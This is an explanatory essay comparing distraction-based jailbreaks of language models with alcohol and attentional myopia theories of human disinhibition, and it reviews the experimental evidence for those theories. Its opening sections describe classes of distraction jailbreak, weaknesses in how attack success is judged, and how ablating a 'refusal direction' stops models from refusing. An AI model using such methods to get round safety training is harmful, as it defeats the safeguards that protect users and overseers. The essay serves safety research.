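# Attentional narrowing theories of disinhibition and distraction-based jailbreaks

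## Refusal, attention and jailbreaks that distract the model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a large language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks seem to work by distracting the model with other material or tasks placed around the request. People who are drunk or preoccupied also do things they would normally hold back from, which psychologists call disinhibition. One explanation, alcohol myopia, is that alcohol narrows attention to the most salient cues, which then govern behaviour. Do distraction-based jailbreaks also succeed by narrowing the model's attention to the most salient cues?

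A model might comply with a buried request for many reasons unrelated to narrowed attention, so its compliance is only weak evidence that distraction works on models as it does on people. The comparison is tempting partly because language models contain components that engineers named "attention", but the shared name is weak evidence too. To assess the comparison, we first need to know what refusal is in a model and what the attention components compute.

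### How models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text, including harmful text. It learns to refuse in later training, which at OpenAI has two stages, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). In the supervised stage, the model learns to imitate example responses. To make these examples for o1 and o3, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer, OpenAI gave a model each request with the written safety rules for its category, recorded the reasoning and the answer, and discarded unsafe answers. It then deleted the rules from the prompts and trained on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, so that the finished model would reason from the rules without having them in its prompt. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, an automated grader scores them, and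 training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For o1 and o3, the score on a safety-related request depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

This method trains the model to separate requests it should answer from requests it should decline, and where a request falls depends heavily on the intent its wording suggests. Yuan and colleagues show this weakness with two prompts asking o3 for the same technical details about pyrotechnics. The model fully answered the neutrally worded prompt but refused the one that sounded malicious. OpenAI changed the reward for GPT-5. A grader now scores each answer from 0 to 1 on both safety and helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores, so a seriously unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however helpful it is. The model can still score well on a dangerous request by giving only general information, or by declining and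 suggesting something safer. In a comparison that varied only the safety training, the new method made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety on openly malicious requests about the same.

With either method, the model learns restraint as a response to something in the prompt. This gives some reason to apply the human theory to models, since it also treats restraint as a response to cues.

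### Jailbreaks that distract

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) defines a jailbreak attack as a transformation of a harmful request into a new prompt, or a change to the settings under which the model runs. Distraction-based jailbreaks transform the request, mainly by changing what surrounds it. They fall into three classes. Some fill the context, placing the request in or after a very long stretch of other text. Some nest tasks, making the request one part of a larger task. Others split the work, giving the model several tasks to do at the same time, with the harmful request among them.

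Jailbreaks that distract the model do not all place the same demand on it. A very long prompt may contain no task besides the request itself, whereas a split task adds work. Only added work clearly resembles what psychologists call cognitive load, the demand a task places on limited attention and working memory.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate, the percentage of harmful test requests with which a model complies under the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this rate counts requests rather than attempts, so it rises with the number of attempts per request. If a model complies with a request one time in a hundred and researchers sample 392 responses, as one study they examine did, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 test requests,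 unmodified and without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta. They drew 50 responses to each at a setting that makes output more random, and counted success on 83 percent of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31 percent for the same model and requests with one response each, though it used a different judge.

The test requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that the earlier study had classified as prohibited political activities and found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

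Then someone has to decide whether each response counts as compliance. With thousands of responses this is almost always an automated judge, either a classifier trained for the purpose or a general chat model with grading instructions. If *a* is the true success rate, the rate that a study can expect to report is

reported rate = (true positive rate × *a*) + (false positive rate × (1 − *a*)),

where the true positive rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two models both have a true rate of 50 percent and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. Because its mistakes lean in different directions for the two models, one appears to fail 60 percent of the time and the other 46.

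Real judges can be much worse than that. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges, a purpose-built classifier and three chat models, with the majority votes of human annotators on 596 responses. The annotators found about 45 percent of the responses harmful. Gao's error figures imply that, on the same responses, the classifier would have labelled about 53 percent harmful, and the chat models about 36, 8 and 3 percent. The chat models were small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so better judges of this type surely exist.

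*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) found that purpose-built judges did only slightly better than chance on 6,642 human-labelled responses to five kinds of attack. The sample was hard because the researchers labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result therefore doesn't estimate the error rate on ordinary test runs, but it does show that judging errors can distort the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

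In a distraction-based jailbreak, a model that carries out several tasks at once may return a harmful answer in the middle of harmless ones, where a judge could miss it. Gao found that adding pleasantries before and after a harmful text reversed between 18 and 69 percent of the chat models' correct verdicts. Such misses would make these attacks look weaker than they are. If distraction instead produces garbled or half-relevant output, false alarms could make the attacks look stronger. Studies that compare short and long prompts therefore need a judge that has been checked on both, even when they use the same judge throughout.

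### What "attention" means in a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design that today's language models build on. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers then revises. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately.

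The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head computes three shorter vectors from every token's vector: a query, a key and a value. The head then scores how well queries and keys match, with higher scores for better matches. For example, to compare the query of a prompt's last token with the key of each token in the prompt, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. It then divides the sum by the square root of the number of entries in each vector to keep the scores in a workable range.

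Next, the softmax function turns the scores into weights. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the weights are always positive and sum to one. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results. The layer combines this output with those of the other heads.

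The original transformer had eight attention heads in each layer. Each head computes queries, keys and values with its own learned parameters, so two heads can weight the same text quite differently. When a model generates text, a mask stops each token from drawing on later ones. The vector at the last position of the prompt determines the first token of the reply, and earlier text can affect that vector only through attention. A harmful request near the beginning of a long prompt can therefore trigger a refusal only if its influence passes through attention heads, directly or in several steps.

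*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) measures how much attention weight the request receives. For each head, it adds up the weights from the last position of the prompt to the tokens of the request. This sum is the request's attention share in that head. Since all the weights from that position sum to one, the share can grow only if the rest of the prompt loses weight.

Transformer attention differs from human attention in several ways. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) describes attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources, and finds that the transformer's version has less in common with biological attention than earlier designs had. In Lindsay's view, it serves mainly to build a good encoding of the text, and its closest relative in psychology may be priming, in which one stimulus changes the processing of the next.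 Each head has its own fixed total of attention, because its weights must sum to one. This resembles a limited resource, but the heads don't share it, so one head can put nearly all its weight on the request while another puts almost none there. *From Cognition to Computation* (Zhao, Xu and Gao, 2024) reports that human and transformer attention also differ in their pathways and in the role of intention. Lindsay also cautions that attention weights do not always explain what a network does.

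*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), defines attention without reference to mechanism, as the ability to focus cognitive resources on particular aspects of stimuli, thoughts or task demands. By that definition, a model could have poor attention for reasons outside its attention heads, or good attention even when its attention weights on an important sentence are tiny. The shared name doesn't show that distraction works the same way in people and transformers.

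### The refusal direction

Attention weights show where a head draws information from, but not whether the model is about to refuse. To detect refusal, researchers mostly rely on an idea from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The idea concerns activations, the vectors that a model computes for each token at each layer. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a concept as a direction in that space.

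Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens that follow the instruction, just before the reply begins. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

refusal direction = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless).

This gives one candidate for each layer and token position. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate instructions while changing other behaviour the least.

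When they then removed the component along this direction from every activation, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing. When they added the direction at a single layer, models refused harmless instructions. One refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The pattern held in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction did little other damage. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found such a direction in a reasoning model too.

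An activation's refusal component is its size along the refusal direction. Researchers can measure it at each layer and track how it changes as they lengthen a prompt or add tasks.

It is less clear how far that number can be trusted. Removing the direction from Llama 2 7B gave a success rate of 79.9 percent on one benchmark when the model ran without its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, but only 22.6 percent with it, so the model could still refuse without the direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, including harmful ones, ones beyond a model's abilities and ones too vague to answer. The directions differed considerably, yet adding any of them increased refusals of both harmless and harmful requests in much the same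 way. With the safety direction removed, models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests they had declined for reasons other than safety. The direction is therefore an effective way to control refusal, and probably a fair measure of it for harmful requests, but it does not account for all refusals.

Arditi and colleagues were unsure what the refusal direction represents, and allowed that it might be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, recounts how Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it. They showed that under some jailbreaks the harmfulness signal remains while the refusal disappears. A distracting prompt might therefore keep the model from registering that a request is harmful, or it might leave that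 signal intact and weaken only its effect on the reply. A fall in the refusal component is compatible with both explanations.

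## How narrowed attention is thought to loosen restraint in people

Alcohol makes some people aggressive, but not everyone, and not every time they drink. A theory of disinhibition has to explain why restraint fails in one situation and holds in another. An older explanation is that alcohol anaesthetises the part of the brain that normally prevents aggression. Bushman and Cooper (1990), in *Effects of Alcohol on Human Aggression*, quote a writer from 1956 who described this as "paralyzing the brakes". This explanation does not account for the variation, which attentional theories attribute to the cues in each situation.

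### From competing cues to alcohol myopia

The psychologists Taylor and Leonard gave an early version of the argument in 1983. They proposed that alcohol increases attention to dominant instigating cues, which prompt an act, while "reducing one's attention to incompatible, inhibitory cues", which give reasons not to act (quoted in Quigley, Levitt and colleagues, 2018, *Alcohol, Self-Regulation and Partner Physical Aggression*). On this view, a drinker whom nobody has provoked should stay peaceful, because alcohol does not supply a motive and there is no dominant instigating cue to attend to.

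Steele and Southwick (1985), in *Alcohol and social behavior I*, predicted when alcohol should loosen restraint most. To hold back, a person has to foresee the bad consequences of an act and recall the standards it would break. Alcohol impairs that thinking, but the impairment can change behaviour only if something is pushing the person to act and they also have reasons not to. When both pressures are strong, the situation involves high inhibition conflict, as when an employee is furious with a manager but afraid of losing the job. Steele and Southwick sorted published experiments by level of conflict and found that intoxicated people behaved 0.1 standard deviations more extremely than sober people under low conflict and 1 standard deviation more extremely under high conflict.

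Steele and Josephs (1990) developed these ideas into alcohol myopia theory. They described the myopia as a "state of shortsightedness" in which immediate, superficially understood aspects of an experience have too much influence on behaviour and emotion (quoted in *Alcohol and Violence in the Emergency Room*, 2013).

Suppose a stranger insults a man in a bar. The insult is loud and recent, so he notices it without effort. To see why he should walk away, he has to remember that he could lose his job over an arrest and work out that a punch might lead to one. Sober, he can keep both the insult and the arrest in mind. After several drinks he can process less at once, so he keeps thinking about the insult and never thinks of the arrest. He may fear arrest as much as ever, but according to the theory, he fails to take it into account.

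A cue can be salient because it stands out from its surroundings, like a red dot among white ones, or because the corresponding thought is already active in the person's mind. Sevincer and Oettingen (2014), in *Alcohol myopia and goal commitment*, give self-ratings as an example. Since most people want to think well of themselves, flattering information comes to mind first, and drunk people rely on it more than sober people do. Giancola and colleagues, in *Alcohol Myopia Revisited* (2010), propose that attention affects aggression through negative feeling, anger, hostile rumination, self-awareness and empathy.

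Statements of the theory differ on which cues narrowed attention favours, and the difference matters a good deal for testing it. Gleason, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Some but Not Others?*, describe alcohol as narrowing attention toward "go" signals and away from "stop" signals. If that were the whole rule, narrowing could only weaken restraint. In the more general form, narrowing favours whichever cue is most salient, which is sometimes a "stop" signal. "Go" signals would then usually be more salient because they tend to be immediate, while the reasons for restraint tend to be remote or abstract.

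### From alcohol to any demand on attention

If people lose restraint because they are short of attention, a demanding second task should affect them much as alcohol does. Traci Mann and Andrew Ward call this extension attentional myopia. They tested it on chronic dieters in *To Eat Or Not To Eat* (2004) and extended it to smoking and aggression in *Attention, Self-Control, And Health Behaviors* (2007). They argue that when attention is scarce, people can focus only on the most salient cues, which then control their behaviour almost entirely. Distracted dieters should therefore eat more when food is the salient cue and less when their diet is.

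In *Taming the white bear*, Wallaert, Ward and Mann (2023) include both external cues and internal ones, such as a desire. Even a dry statistic about fat content can affect how much people eat if it is salient enough. Wallaert and colleagues choose second tasks that tax attention without overwhelming it, because a much harder task can stop people from attending to anything else. Neither cue would then affect them, and the theory would no longer predict whether they will show more restraint or less.

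A prohibition can itself be an instigating cue. Wallaert and colleagues argue that an instruction not to think of a white bear provokes reactance, an urge to restore a threatened freedom, and that this urge is hard to resist when attention is limited. The psychologist Daniel Wegner had attributed such failures to two processes, an effortful one that steers thoughts away from the bear and a nearly automatic one that checks for bear thoughts. In his account, a heavy mental load impairs only the first. Both accounts predict failure under load. But attentional myopia also predicts that people will do better with a less forbidding instruction, which Wallaert and colleagues found and Wegner's account does not obviously explain.

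### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Each cue has a strength, meaning how much the person cares about it, and a salience, meaning how readily it draws attention. The share of attention that a cue receives is

weight = salienceᵏ ÷ (sum of salienceᵏ over both cues),

so the two weights sum to one, as softmax weights do in a transformer. The pressure to act is then

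net pressure = (instigating weight × instigating strength) − (inhibiting weight × inhibiting strength).

The person acts if the result is positive and holds back if it is negative. The exponent *k* represents narrowing, because raising the saliences to a higher power gives the larger one a bigger share. *k* is 1 when the person is sober and undistracted and 3 when attention is narrow.

Suppose a dieter has a milkshake on the table. The milkshake has strength 5 and salience 3, and the diet has strength 8 and salience 2. With *k* = 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, so the net pressure is 3.0 − 3.2 = −0.2 and the dieter narrowly abstains. With *k* = 3, the weights are 27/35 and 8/35, or about 0.77 and 0.23. The net pressure rises to about +2.0, and the dieter drinks the milkshake even though the diet still matters more to them.

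The table gives the net pressure for this case and three variations on it. The strengths stay at 5 and 8 except in the last row.

| Situation | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milkshake more salient (3 against 2) | −0.2 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Diet more salient (3 against 2) | −2.8 | −4.0 | −5.0 |
| Both equally salient | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Milkshake more salient, diet weak (strength 1) | +2.6 | +3.2 | +3.6 |

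The second row shows the predicted reversal, in which narrowed attention makes a dieter more restrained if a reminder of the diet is the most salient thing in the room. Ward and Mann's *Control Yourself* (2022) presents this as the exception and says that divided attention typically loosens restraint.

Comparing the first row with the last gives the conflict prediction. Narrowing changes the net pressure by the shift in weight, about 0.17, multiplied by the sum of the two strengths. The change is 2.2 for the committed dieter and 1.0 for the half-hearted one. The committed dieter also switches from abstaining to drinking the milkshake, whereas the half-hearted dieter drinks it in either state. Without a diet, the milkshake would have all the weight at every value of *k*, so narrowing would change nothing.

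Quigley and colleagues read the theories differently. They take them to predict that alcohol most readily promotes aggression when instigation is high *or* inhibition is low. In the table, the half-hearted dieter feels the most pressure to act when attention is narrow, but narrowing adds less to that pressure. Researchers who record only how drunk people behave could therefore mistake people who had little restraint to begin with for people who lost it when they drank. To test the conflict prediction, they need to compare drunk and sober behaviour in the same situation.

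More narrowing should also have more effect, as it does in the first row. The dieter's decision flips at a *k* of about 1.16, so a slight loss of attention can change the decision when the two sides are nearly balanced. Further narrowing adds less and less, since the pressure can never exceed the milkshake's full strength of 5. Steele and Southwick found that the effect of conflict grew with the dose of alcohol, which matches this prediction. The formula doesn't cover the overwhelming loads that Wallaert and colleagues avoid, because it always divides all of a person's attention between the two cues.

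When the cues are equally salient, as in the third row, narrowing has no effect. Testing the theory therefore depends heavily on knowing which cue is more salient. If researchers decide this after seeing what people did, they can fit the theory to any result by calling the food salient when dieters ate and the diet salient when they did not. They need to establish each cue's salience beforehand, ideally by changing it themselves.

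### Weak brakes and learned expectations

A modern version of the failing-brake idea holds that alcohol directly impairs response inhibition, the ability to stop an action that is under way or about to begin. Psychologists often measure it with a go/no-go task, in which participants respond quickly to one kind of stimulus and withhold the response to another. The review *Neurobiology of Aggression* (2023) reports that alcohol makes people respond on such a task before they have fully evaluated the stimulus. *Alcohol responses, cognitive impairment, and alcohol-related negative consequences*, a placebo-controlled experiment with 82 moderate-to-heavy drinkers, also found that alcohol impaired response inhibition.

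Like alcohol myopia, this account predicts that alcohol will have the largest effect under inhibition conflict, since impaired inhibition makes no difference to someone who was not holding back. Both accounts also predict a larger effect at a higher dose. They differ on the reversal prediction, because impaired inhibition gives a person no reason to become more restrained when a warning is the most salient cue. MacDonald, Fong and colleagues (2000) used this difference in *Alcohol Myopia and Condom Use* to test the theories against each other. Disinhibition, as they define it, predicts that drunk people will take risks whatever the cues around them.

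The accounts also differ on what the drinker is thinking about. If alcohol weakens the ability to stop an action, the man in the bar might think clearly about being arrested and still throw the punch, but according to alcohol myopia he barely considers arrest. Alcohol may both weaken this ability and narrow attention, in which case a salient warning would help less than the attentional theory alone implies.

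Under expectancy theory, the drug doesn't have to do any of this. People learn how drunk people are supposed to behave, and behave that way when they believe they are drunk. Bushman and Cooper describe two forms of the idea. In one, drinkers can "blame the bottle" for what they do. In the other, which comes from the anthropologists MacAndrew and Edgerton (1969), many societies treat drinking occasions as a time out from the usual rules. Expectancy theory can explain why drunken conduct varies between societies, which is hard to explain if alcohol simply disables restraint. But it does little to explain the effects of a memory task, because people don't learn to associate memorising digits with misbehaviour. If such a task loosens restraint in the same way as alcohol, beliefs about alcohol cannot be the whole explanation.

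To separate the drug from the belief, psychologists use the balanced-placebo design. As Abbey, Zawacki and colleagues (2001), in *Alcohol and Sexual Assault*, set it out, researchers assign participants at random to four groups:

| | Receives alcohol | Receives no alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects alcohol** | Alcohol group | Placebo group |
| **Expects no alcohol** | Antiplacebo group | Control group |

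Comparing the antiplacebo group with the control group tests alcohol's chemical effect, since neither group thinks it is drinking alcohol, while comparing the placebo group with the control group tests the effect of belief, since neither has had any. In the experiments on aggression that Bushman and Cooper combined, neither difference was reliably above zero, but only four studies contributed to the first comparison and six to the second.

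Many experiments leave out the antiplacebo group. *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments* (2013) omitted it on ethical grounds, since researchers would have had to give people alcohol while telling them they were getting none. Comparing people who drink alcohol with people who wrongly believe they do still holds belief constant, as long as the deception works. The deception may be hard to maintain at high doses, where participants can feel whether they are drunk.

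Bushman and Cooper caution that the placebo group may not be a neutral baseline. Regular drinkers may have learned a bodily reaction to the taste and smell of alcohol that counteracts the drug, and a placebo drink could set off this reaction with no drug to counteract.

Even a perfect balanced-placebo experiment can show only that alcohol itself has an effect, not that it narrows attention. Alcohol myopia and impaired response inhibition could both explain that effect, so researchers have to vary the cues as well as the drink to distinguish them.

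### Self-control as a resource that runs down

In another account, people lose restraint because they have used up their capacity for self-control. Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term ego depletion in 1998 for the idea that all acts of self-control draw on one limited resource. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* (2018) compares willpower in this model to a muscle that tires. Englert and Bertrams (2021) describe the standard two-stage experiment in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*. Some participants first do a task that requires self-control while others do one that doesn't, and then everyone does a second task that requires it. In an example from Muraven (2002), people who had first suppressed thoughts of a white bear were worse at hiding their amusement at a funny video than people who had solved simple arithmetic problems.

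Under attentional myopia, a demanding task narrows attention only while the person is doing it, so restraint should recover soon after the task ends. Depletion outlasts the task, and it depends on how much self-control the first task took rather than on how much attention is free now. Depletion also predicts only weaker restraint, whereas attentional myopia predicts that a salient reminder of a diet would make a distracted person eat less than an undistracted one.

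Depletion once looked like the best supported of these theories. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* that their earlier meta-analysis of published studies found an effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Other researchers then reanalyzed it and found that small studies with large effects had inflated the average, and that the corrected effect was close to zero.

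The two researchers went on to lead a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. As Drummond and Philipp (2017) describe in a commentary also titled *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, participants did an easy or a difficult version of a task involving the letter "e", and then a test in which they had to resist misleading information. The difficult version had a trivial effect that did not differ significantly from zero. Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the first task was too weak. In the original version, participants first got used to crossing out every "e" and then had to override the habit under more complicated rules. The replication kept the complicated rules but left out the habit-forming stage, which removed much of the need for self-control.

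A later replication, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), gave the depletion effect a better chance of appearing. It tested 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories, each using one of two procedures. The effect was 0.06 standard deviations, again not significant, and the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of roughly 0.3. An exploratory analysis found a larger effect among participants who reported more fatigue. Englert and Bertrams maintain that the test is inconclusive. Longer or harder work may still deplete self-control, but after two large failed replications, the effect in ordinary laboratory versions is probably very small, if it exists.

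The replications measured restraint after a demanding task, not during one, so these failures do not count directly against attentional myopia. They do remove a competing explanation for some experiments on distracted people, since a brief task that requires self-control seems to have little after-effect. They are also a reason for caution about published averages. The effect of 0.62 and the contrast between high and low conflict that Steele and Southwick reported both came from meta-analyses, which reflect any bias in which studies get published.

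## Experiments on intoxicated and distracted people

Many experiments have measured how drunk or distracted people behave when a temptation is salient. Far fewer have made a reason for restraint salient instead. Those experiments test the reversal prediction, and so distinguish narrowed attention from weakened inhibition.

### When the tempting cue is salient

Alcohol seems to make people more responsive to excuses for drink-driving without changing their general opinion of it. In a laboratory experiment and two field studies, drunk and sober participants were equally negative when researchers asked general questions about driving after drinking. When the question included a mitigating condition, such as driving only a short distance, the drunk participants were significantly less negative than the sober ones.

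MacDonald and colleagues found a similar pattern in intentions to have unprotected sex. When a situation contained impelling cues, their term for instigating ones, drunk participants reported stronger intentions than sober participants. *Alcohol's effects on sexual decision making* adds a measure of attention. Drunk participants attended more to impelling cues and reported greater intentions to take sexual risks, and the difference in attention statistically accounted for alcohol's whole effect on intentions. This is closer to evidence for the mechanism, but this kind of analysis can't establish whether the attention or the intention came first, because people who already lean towards a risk may pay more attention to whatever favours it.

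Distraction can have the same effect as alcohol. In *Self-Control Of Smoking*, Westling, Mann and Ward (2006) exposed participants to cues that encouraged smoking, and those under high cognitive load smoked more than those under low load. Ward and Mann (2000) had already reported that dieters ate more under high cognitive load. Beliefs about how drunk people behave can't explain these results, since nobody had been drinking, but weakened inhibition could.

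The conflict prediction should hold under either explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than Steele and Southwick's early comparison suggested. In 1996, Ito and colleagues combined 49 studies of alcohol and aggression. The level of inhibition conflict affected how much drunk and sober participants differed, but it did not adequately explain why results varied so much between studies. The difference also shrank as provocation increased. Provocation is an instigating cue, so stronger provocation should have widened the difference if participants still had reasons to hold back. They may no longer have had them, because retaliating against someone who has badly provoked you can feel justified, and then sober people retaliate too. This would reconcile the result with the theory, but confirming it would require a study that measured inhibition separately.

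### Tests of the reversal prediction

MacDonald and colleagues also used cues that discouraged risk. In three of their four studies these cues were subtle, and drunk participants reported intentions as cautious as those of sober participants. In the fourth the cues were strong, and drunk participants reported more cautious intentions than sober participants. Only the fourth study found a reversal, but the other three also count against the view that drunk people take more risks whatever the cues. All four studies measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do.

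*To Eat Or Not To Eat* reports the corresponding test for distraction, which measured behaviour. Chronic dieters held either a one-digit or a nine-digit number in memory while they had the chance to eat, and the researchers made either the diet or a milkshake salient. As predicted, those remembering nine digits ate more when the milkshake was salient and less when the diet was. Mann and Ward described the reduced eating as the first evidence that limited attention can improve self-control. Participants' reports of their thoughts also supported the idea that attention was responsible.

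In their second study of smoking, Westling and colleagues replaced the encouraging cues with discouraging ones, and participants under high load smoked less than those under low load, another reversal. However, each study used only one type of cue, so the effects of encouraging and discouraging cues can only be compared across studies. A single experiment that randomly assigned smokers to either type would give stronger evidence.

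Wallaert, Ward and Mann (2014), in *Reducing Smoking Among Distracted Individuals*, tested the idea outside the laboratory. Twenty-three undergraduate smokers looked at a prominent health warning at regular intervals during two five-day phases. In one phase, they also did a distracting task while looking. They reported smoking significantly less than at baseline in that phase, but not in the phase with the warning alone.

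The result favours the reversal but does not fit the theory neatly. Participants were distracted while they looked at the warning, but they must have made most of their decisions about smoking at other times, when their attention was free. If distraction narrows attention only while it lasts, it should not have affected those decisions. The distracting task may instead have changed how people took in the warning, for example by leaving them less able to argue with it. The sample was also very small, and participants counted their own cigarettes.

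Mann and Ward worked on all of these tests except the one by MacDonald and colleagues. Their results are encouraging because they are consistent and cover two behaviours. But small studies of ego depletion also produced a run of positive results, and the effect shrank to almost nothing in a large preregistered replication. The reversal prediction still needs a replication of that kind.

### Distraction that calms drinkers

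Distraction can also make drunk people less aggressive. In Giancola and Corman's *Alcohol and Aggression* (2007), participants exchanged mild electric shocks with a fictitious opponent. A moderately demanding memory task reduced the aggression of drunk participants to below the level of a placebo group. A second study varied the memory load. Remembering four elements in order reduced drunk participants' aggression, but larger and smaller loads did not.

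This is not a test of the reversal prediction, because the memory task gave participants no reason to hold back. It took their attention away from the provocation. The formula in the earlier worked example shows why that might help drunk people most. Suppose the provocation has strength 5 and salience 3, and the reasons for restraint have strength 1 and salience 2. The memory task is a third cue with salience 6 and strength 0, since it favours neither choice. The net pressure to retaliate is then:

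| | Sober (*k* = 1) | Drunk (*k* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory task | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Memory task | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Without the task, the drunk person is under more pressure to retaliate than the sober one. Adding the task reverses this, because narrowing concentrates the drunk person's attention on the task and the provocation loses most of its weight. The formula gives this result only if the task is clearly more salient than the provocation and the reasons for restraint are weak.

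The formula also accounts for one side of the V, because a very easy task has little salience and leaves most of the drinker's attention on the provocation. It does not account for the other side, because a harder task should draw even more attention and reduce aggression further. Participants may have given up on the hardest tasks and turned their attention back to the opponent. Frustration with those tasks might also have made them more aggressive.

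An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *An attention allocation model for the effects of alcohol on aggression* (1992), a Virginia Tech thesis, an accomplice provoked 64 college men, and the experimenter then distracted some of them. The results suggested that the distracted drinkers were the most aggressive and the undistracted drinkers the least. Defenders of the theory could say that the distraction was too weak or too strong, but if the effect of load is V-shaped, they could explain almost any result this way unless researchers work out in advance which load counts as moderate.

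### Distraction and eating

Researchers have tested distraction's effect on eating far more often than on smoking or aggression. A 2013 meta-analysis of ten studies found that distracted people ate more, by 0.39 standard deviations. *Eating while distracted* (2026), by Gough, Traci Mann (who helped to develop attentional myopia) and colleagues, updated it with studies published up to 2024. The update included 40 studies that measured how much people ate during the distraction, which provided 95 comparisons of a more distracted condition with a less distracted one. On average, distraction raised intake by 0.123 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.051).

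The results varied a great deal with the kind of study. In this table, a positive number means that distracted people ate more.

| Comparisons | Number | Difference (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95 | 0.123 | −0.001 to 0.246 |
| Passive distractor, such as television | 35 | 0.272 | 0.128 to 0.417 |
| Cognitively demanding distractor | 33 | 0.202 | −0.028 to 0.432 |
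| Physically demanding distractor | 27 | −0.139 | −0.334 to 0.057 |
| Control group only ate | 49 | 0.216 | 0.092 to 0.339 |
| Control group also had a task | 46 | 0.011 | −0.209 to 0.231 |
| Studies before 2012 | 21 | 0.433 | 0.217 to 0.650 |
| Studies from 2012 onwards | 74 | 0.024 | −0.108 to 0.157 |

Cognitively demanding distractors match the theory most closely. Their estimated effect on food intake is not significant, but the interval runs from a very slight decrease to a fairly large increase, so the result is inconclusive. The effect also doesn't differ significantly from that of passive distractors (P = 0.705). Physically demanding distractors occupied the hands or mouth, so they may have reduced intake simply by getting in the way of eating.

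The clear effect of passive distractors supports the theory less than it seems to. Watching television demands less attention than a memory task, so under the theory it should narrow attention less and have a smaller effect on restraint. Gough and colleagues point out that television and music might also affect appetite by changing people's mood, which few of the studies checked.

Publication bias is a more serious problem. Effects were larger in small studies than in big ones, as would be expected if small studies with null results often went unpublished. When Gough and colleagues used a standard method to fill in the studies that seemed to be missing, the average effect fell to −0.024. Such corrections are rough, since small and large studies can differ for other reasons. A change in the type of distractor also partly explains the decline over time, since passive distractors made up 52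 percent of the older comparisons and only 32 percent of the newer ones. Even so, 49 of the 50 studies in the full review lacked an adequate preregistration, and 43 did not deal adequately with the risk that participants would guess the study's aim and behave accordingly.

For eating, this evidence gives only weak support to the claim in *Control Yourself* that divided attention typically loosens restraint.

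The pooled average cannot test the reversal prediction, however. The theory predicts effects in opposite directions, and averaging cancels them out. Suppose load raises eating by 0.4 standard deviations when food is the more salient cue and lowers it by 0.4 when the diet is. If food was more salient in 65 percent of the comparisons, the average would be

(0.65 × 0.4) − (0.35 × 0.4) = 0.12,

which is almost exactly what Gough and colleagues found. A uniform increase of 0.12 in every comparison, whatever the cues, would give the same average. To tell these possibilities apart, one would have to sort the studies by which cue was more salient and compare the groups. Gough and colleagues did not sort them this way, and it would be hard to do reliably for studies that never set out to vary the cues. For studies of eating during distraction, they also excluded distractors designed to include food-related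 content, such as programmes with food advertisements.

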